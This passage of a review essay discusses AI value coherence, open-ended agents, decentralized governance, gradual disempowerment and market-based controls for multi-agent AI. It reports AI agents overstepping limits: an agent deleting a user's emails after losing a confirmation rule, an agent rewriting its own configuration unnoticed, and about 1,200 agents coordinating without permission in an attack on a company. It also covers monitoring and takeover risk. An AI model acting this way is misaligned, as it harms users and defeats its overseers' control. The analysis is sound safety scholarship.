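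Later researchers have questioned how coherent the preferences are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They discarded unclear sets, which left 100, and compared every version in those sets with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison only if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

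The standard version of GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time, or 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% of the time, or 74.3% with reasoning, so larger models were not always more coherent.

The test is strict because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 74.3% would mean that only about one in twenty steps between versions was a dip, and 41.3% would mean about one in seven. These preferences are noisy but far from random. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that larger models are steadily turning into utility maximizers.

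Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences affect anything else a model does. They measured the preferences of seven models and again found them coherent. They then gave the models writing tasks and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was the best. For each task, they compared a version promising an outcome the model ranked highly with a version promising one it ranked low. Other models judged the work without seeing the promises.

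Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. Work done on the promise of funding something harmful was worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So values that developers had tried to instil may have affected behaviour, while preferences that emerged unplanned did not.

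Other work finds gaps between what models say and what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models to state preferences, and cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' actual choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier evidence that how consistent a model's values appear depends heavily on how researchers ask about them.

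Veitas and Weinbaum can fairly say that a single utility function describes these models poorly, but that does not make the models harmless or show that fixed values cannot last. Mazeika, Ajayi, Zhou and their colleagues all measured models that had already been trained. A direct test of whether values last would give a system certain values, let it learn from its own experience for months or years, and measure the values again. None of these measurements can settle whether imposing values is wrong, because that depends on whether a model has interests. GPT-4o's answers ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that such answers reveal anything a model cares about.

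### Open-endedness as a source of danger

Some safety researchers accept that AI may become open-ended and are more concerned because of it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. They call a system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable. Output is novel if someone who stopped watching today would always face later outputs that were harder to predict, and learnable if watching for longer improves the predictions. Weinbaum and Veitas instead define open-endedness by how agents and goals form.

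This reverses Goertzel's diagnosis. A fixed reward at least gives people some basis for predicting what a system will do, since it will do whatever earns more reward. An open-ended system gives them no such basis, and a safety check may stop being valid as the system changes. Sheth and colleagues express this as a condition on expected harm. The expected harm of an output may be below the acceptable limit at the time of the check, while that of a later output exceeds it.

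The researchers acknowledge that a system can meet the definition's criteria of novelty and learnability without losing alignment. A system that produced ever stranger poems, for example, could be open-ended and harmless. Goertzel's complaint about orthogonality applies here too, since a failure can be possible without being likely.

Their real cases involve OpenClaw, a software agent that people can connect to their own accounts. One user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The case is more useful for showing how much harm a short-lived error can do. It is a poor example of open-endedness because the agent was still pursuing its assigned task and had only lost a restriction.

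In another reported case, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This is closer to an agent revising its own standards, and it gives some support to the idea that values drift, but none to the idea that drift is safe.

Sheth and colleagues do not want to stop open-ended research. They propose continuous monitoring, a few rules that a system must never break, and limits on how much its output can change from one step to the next. They also consider the hope, similar to Goertzel's, that groups of open-ended agents will become cooperative without outside control, but reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last over long periods in the outside world.

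Minai (2025), an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, accepts more of Veitas's premise in *Position Paper*. Minai thinks that an AGI's values would emerge from interacting with its environment and could change as it learned. A useful AGI would need imagination, its own motivation and lifelong learning, and these would also let it deceive and disobey. Its "factory settings" for good behaviour might fade, or it might deliberately discard them. Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle.

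Minai instead proposes "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time. People already expect about this much from each other and from trained animals. To achieve it, developers would build in some helpful traits, possibly permanent ones, and teach values in stages from the start, as parents do with children. The usual method adds values after a model has learned most of what it knows, which Minai compares to civilizing an adult raised by wolves.

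Minai largely agrees that fixed values may not last, but still wants developers to impose values early and deeply. These positions are in some tension, because permanent traits are also set in advance by developers. Minai admits that even deeply trained values could fail under stress.

The standard may also be too loose for a powerful machine. An agent that made a million decisions a day and behaved acceptably in 99.99% of them would behave unacceptably 100 times a day. A superintelligence's lapses might do more damage than a person's usually do. Minai acknowledges the danger, counts self-preservation among the basic drives of any general intelligence, and doubts that people could restrain a much more intelligent AGI any better than chimpanzees can restrain people. If so, people would have to live with the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives.

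## Evolutionary analogy and simulation as support for distributed governance

Minai's plan depends on how developers bring up each machine, but Veitas and Weinbaum pay more attention to the society the machines will join. In their 2014 paper, they argue that the traits of future agents, which include people, AI systems, companies and even cities, matter much less than how those agents interact. If they are right, safety depends less on fixing any one AI's values than on how a large, varied population copes with failure.

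### Why they distrust control

Their argument starts from the idea that technology lets people do more with less but also amplifies their mistakes. Dense connections let a local shock spread around the world, as when air travel spreads a disease. Feedback makes shocks grow. For example, traders who expect a share price to fall sell their shares, which pushes the price down. Change also speeds up until events move faster than institutions can understand them.

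The usual response to a shock is to restrict what people and organizations can do. Veitas and Weinbaum compare this to protecting an injured limb long after it has healed, which leaves it stiff and more vulnerable than before. They blame the habit of treating society as a machine whose designers tune every part for efficiency and expect none to fail. One faulty bit can disrupt a large computer system built this way, while a brain loses thousands of neurons a day with little effect.

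They also think prediction is becoming less reliable. Measuring 1,000 people gives a good estimate of average height, and even the tallest person alive is not far from that average. But no sample of people's wealth shows how rich the richest person is. Many features of modern society, such as influence and the reach of a news story, are distributed more like wealth than height.

Veitas and Weinbaum see three possible paths from here. The first is collapse through a cascade of disasters. The second is an attempt to control progress by force, which they expect to be about as violent as collapse and to sacrifice much of what progress offers. The third is abundance and flourishing. The international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would be an example of the second path, but Veitas and Weinbaum do not explain why control has to be violent. They also leave out mixed cases, in which governments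 tightly control a few dangerous technologies and leave the rest alone.

### Evolution's cheap experiments

To reach the third path, society would have to become "antifragile", a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. Shocks harm fragile things, while resilient things withstand them and antifragile things gain from them. The authors' model is life, which has lasted for billions of years even though most species have died out. The failure of one species does little harm to the rest of life, while a successful species spreads and becomes the starting point for new variants.

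The same reasoning can apply to investment. Suppose a society spends 1 on each of 1,000 small projects, and each has a 1% chance of bringing in 200. On average ten succeed and bring in 2,000, twice what the society spent, and nobody has to predict which ten. Veitas and Weinbaum conclude that governance should move from control to experimentation, which means trying many things, dropping failures quickly and building on what works. They add that prediction still works better in stable conditions.

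In a World of Views, their picture of a future society, worldviews play the role of species. A worldview is a group's shared set of beliefs, values and ways of acting. Diversity means there are several ways of doing anything, so if one fails, another can take over. Modularity means a worldview consists of fairly independent parts, so a community can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Openness means communities tolerate their rivals and borrow from them, so they can benefit from others' experiments without taking the risk themselves.

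Veitas and Weinbaum expect people to deal mostly with others who share their worldview, so failures would stay local while successes spread. They admit that amplifying only the good events would require perfect prediction, so they rely instead on communities seeing what has worked elsewhere. This is reasonable when failures show up quickly. But an AI system that made everyone's work easier for five years before it did any harm would look like a success. Openness would help it spread, and so would the dense connections that worry Veitas and Weinbaum.

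### Governance without values set in advance

Distributed social governance, their proposal for running such a society, has to maintain a sustainable platform that everyone depends on, allow different kinds of intelligence to coexist in the same physical and computing space, and give them a medium in which to communicate and develop together. Voluntary groups would replace nation states, and people could belong to several at once. Someone who wanted to send astronauts to Mars would contribute their own money or skills instead of relying on a government to allocate taxes. If one organization collapsed, others with overlapping roles would take over its work.

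The rules would coordinate agents without giving them a set of values. Veitas and Weinbaum say the rules would not set aims such as protecting the weak from the powerful or preventing environmental damage. This extends to society their view that intelligence forms its own goals. But maintaining a platform and letting others coexist on it are also values. Cooperation would be optional except for the support the shared platform needs, and Veitas and Weinbaum do not say who would compel an agent that refused this support or tried to take over the platform.

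They hope abundance will make aggressive competition pointless. That may be true for food or housing, but an agent with big enough ambitions could still run short of energy or computing power.

Their main evidence is open-source software, which volunteers develop in public and anyone can use. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it ran on about half the world's web servers. This shows that loose, voluntary groups can outdo large companies. However, an abandoned software project rarely hurts anyone, and open-source developers work within countries whose courts enforce their licences.

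Veitas and Weinbaum compare their strategy to that of a crew lost at sea without a map, who send small boats in different directions. If each of 20 boats has a 10% chance of finding land, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will. On average, though, 18 find nothing, and Veitas and Weinbaum acknowledge that many may never return.

They are equally frank about the society they want, which "does not promise or assume a peaceful and safe world for every individual". They say it protects the continued expansion of intelligence and the affluence this brings. For anyone worried about human survival, this is a large concession, because intelligence could go on expanding without people. Veitas and Weinbaum want to avoid fatal errors, but they offer no way to recognize one in advance.

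### A simulated barter market

In his thesis, Veitas tried out decentralized coordination in a software simulation called OfferNets. It builds on Goertzel's idea of an economy in which people and programs swap goods and services without money. Barter is difficult because two people rarely each have exactly what the other wants, but three or more people can trade in a loop. For example, one person has a bicycle and wants a guitar, another has a guitar and wants a lamp, and a third has a lamp and wants a bicycle. All three can get what they want if someone finds the loop.

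OfferNets represents each item as a number between 0 and 1. The similarity of two items is 1 minus the difference between their numbers, so an offer of 0.62 and a demand for 0.60 have a similarity of 0.98. The program links two items if their similarity reaches a chosen threshold, then looks for loops among the links.

Veitas compared two ways of finding similar items. A centralized search collects every item in the network and compares each one with all the others, so 1,000 items require 499,500 comparisons. In a decentralized search, each agent looks only at the items of its acquaintances, their acquaintances and so on, up to a set number of steps. Many agents search at the same time, and none of them needs to see the whole network.

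For each test, he scattered a chain of matching items among randomly chosen agents and added one agent whose offer and demand closed the chain into a loop. He then timed both methods on the same network. He ran 1,554 simulations, which took 757 hours in total, and varied the number of agents, the length of the chain, the similarity threshold and how far agents could search.

The centralized search was almost always faster. The decentralized search seemed slightly faster when the network had few links between items, but it slowed down quickly as the links multiplied. In randomly connected networks, decentralized searches of five or ten steps often missed loops that existed. Searches of 30 steps usually found them but tended to take longer. Veitas also tested "small-world" networks, in which short paths connect all the agents. These paths had at most ten steps, so a ten-step search was guaranteed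 to find the loop. But Veitas knew in advance that ten steps would be enough, which an agent inside the network would not know.

Veitas does not consider the comparison a fair test, because the task had a known goal, which favours efficiency. He thinks decentralized methods are for situations where nobody knows what to look for. He points out that evolution also looks like "a huge waste of resources" to anyone who counts only the species alive today.

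This is a fair defence, but it means the simulation provides no evidence for the advantage Veitas cares about. He doubts that ordinary hypothesis testing can measure how well a system handles uncertainty, but some tests seem possible, such as removing agents or changing what they want halfway through and counting how many loops each method still finds. Some centralization can make a system sturdier. A study of networks by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, which Veitas cites, found that a few highly connected hubs help a network survive random damage but make it more vulnerable to deliberate attack.

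A model of barter can show what is lost when agents coordinate without a centre. In AI governance, a missed match could mean that one group discovers a dangerous flaw and the groups that need to know never hear about it. OfferNets has little bearing on safety beyond that. Its agents cannot seize each other's goods, and the experiment ends when they find a loop, before anyone trades. The simulation also leaves out how goals form, because each item's value is fixed. In a flea market, Veitas's own example of a real market, buyers discover what they want by browsing and haggling.

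### From barter to computing power

NuNet, Veitas's company, applies a similar idea to computing. Its software lets programs find spare capacity on devices and in data centres with different owners, and pay for it directly in the network's own digital token. No central server allocates the capacity. The network has been live since March 2, 2026.

NuNet's rules are less open-ended than the 2014 vision. The NuNet Foundation, a Swiss non-profit with Veitas, Weinbaum and Goertzel on its council, says it does not leave everything to spontaneous self-organization. Anyone who wants to help govern the network must first accept its core values, which include care for humanity and all life, doing no harm and decentralized governance. The first council members are among the people who conceived the project, and community members are to elect the council for the term starting in 2029. These rules look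 sensible, but they abandon the idea of governing without values set in advance.

NuNet also advertises that it has no single point of failure and that programs can find resources themselves and move between machines while running. These features protect programs when a server breaks down, but they might also make a harmful program harder to stop.

### When a failure is permanent

The evolutionary analogy is weakest on human extinction, the risk that most concerns AI safety researchers. Life has survived because each extinction removed one species and left many others. Veitas and Weinbaum explain that each level of life gains its strength from the fragility of the level below, so that ecosystems adapt through trial and error among species, and species through trial and error among individuals. On that account, humanity is one of the trials, and life could continue without it.

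Investing in more experiments normally makes a success more likely, but it also makes extinction more likely if any one of them could cause it. Suppose 100 groups each run one AI project a year, and each project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Over a century, the chance of extinction is about 63%, compared with about 1% if only one group did this. Life's long record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to look back on it if life had died out.

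Veitas and Weinbaum could reply that central control has a similar problem. If one authority supervises all AI and makes a serious mistake, nobody escapes the consequences. This is a good reason to try out different laws, schools and uses of AI, as long as failures stay small and reversible, but it doesn't justify free experimentation with systems that could kill everyone. Veitas and Weinbaum say that risks should be calculated, so they might accept this distinction. But then someone would have to enforce it on every group, including those that disagreed.

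### Losing influence without a takeover

An AI society could also go badly for people without any single disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output, and governments rely on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people are needed less. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose to companies that do not. In some oil-rich states, governments that can do without taxes from their citizens already have less reason to listen to them.

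Kulveit and colleagues also describe culture as evolving, with ideas and practices competing to spread. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, an ideology can survive without human followers. An early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now prompt similar behaviour in other companies' models. Worldviews could therefore multiply, as Veitas and Weinbaum hope, while doing less and less for people.

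Voluntary funding could make the problem worse. In a World of Views, projects go ahead if participants put resources into them. If AI-run organizations held nine-tenths of the resources, people could still join any group, but they would control only a tenth of the spending. State payments might replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

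This drift could occur even if every AI followed its instructions exactly. That supports Veitas and Weinbaum's view that interactions matter more than individual agents, but undermines their hope that self-organized interactions will turn out well.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of account for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did essential work, they would keep much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

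### Adding designed controls

Some researchers also focus on large groups of agents but don't trust them to organize themselves. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally intelligent. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might gather company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth coordinates the work. Tomašev and colleagues think such a group might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch what agents send and sell to each other more easily than they can interpret what happens inside one model.

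But the overseers would need rules and tools. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in a market that connects to the internet and the financial system only through monitored channels. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would build up a reputation. Before high-risk work, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it caused harm through malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for instance, one group of agents started hoarding resources. Authorized people could interrupt any agent and the work it had passed on to others.

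*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) contrasts economies that people design with those that arise spontaneously, and describes the default as agents joining the existing human economy. The World of Views is closer to this default than to the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

Keeping agents apart may be difficult. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate environments began coordinating without permission, and how many of them took part in an attack on another company. AI agents can evidently organize themselves, as Veitas and Weinbaum expected, but these agents did so against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

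Tomašev and colleagues combine isolation with other layers of protection because any one layer could fail. If each of four layers misses 10% of dangers independently of the others, only 1 danger in 10,000 gets past them all, but if they all share the same blind spot, it could be 1 in 10. Agents built from copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, so Veitas and Weinbaum's case for diversity is useful here. Using different models for the agents and for the systems that monitor them would make shared blind spots less likely.

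Nobody has tested the full set of controls, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small, well-defined markets. They warn that the number of transactions could overwhelm human checkers, and that careful agents could lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time and money. They propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but these would work only if buyers were willing to pay the difference.
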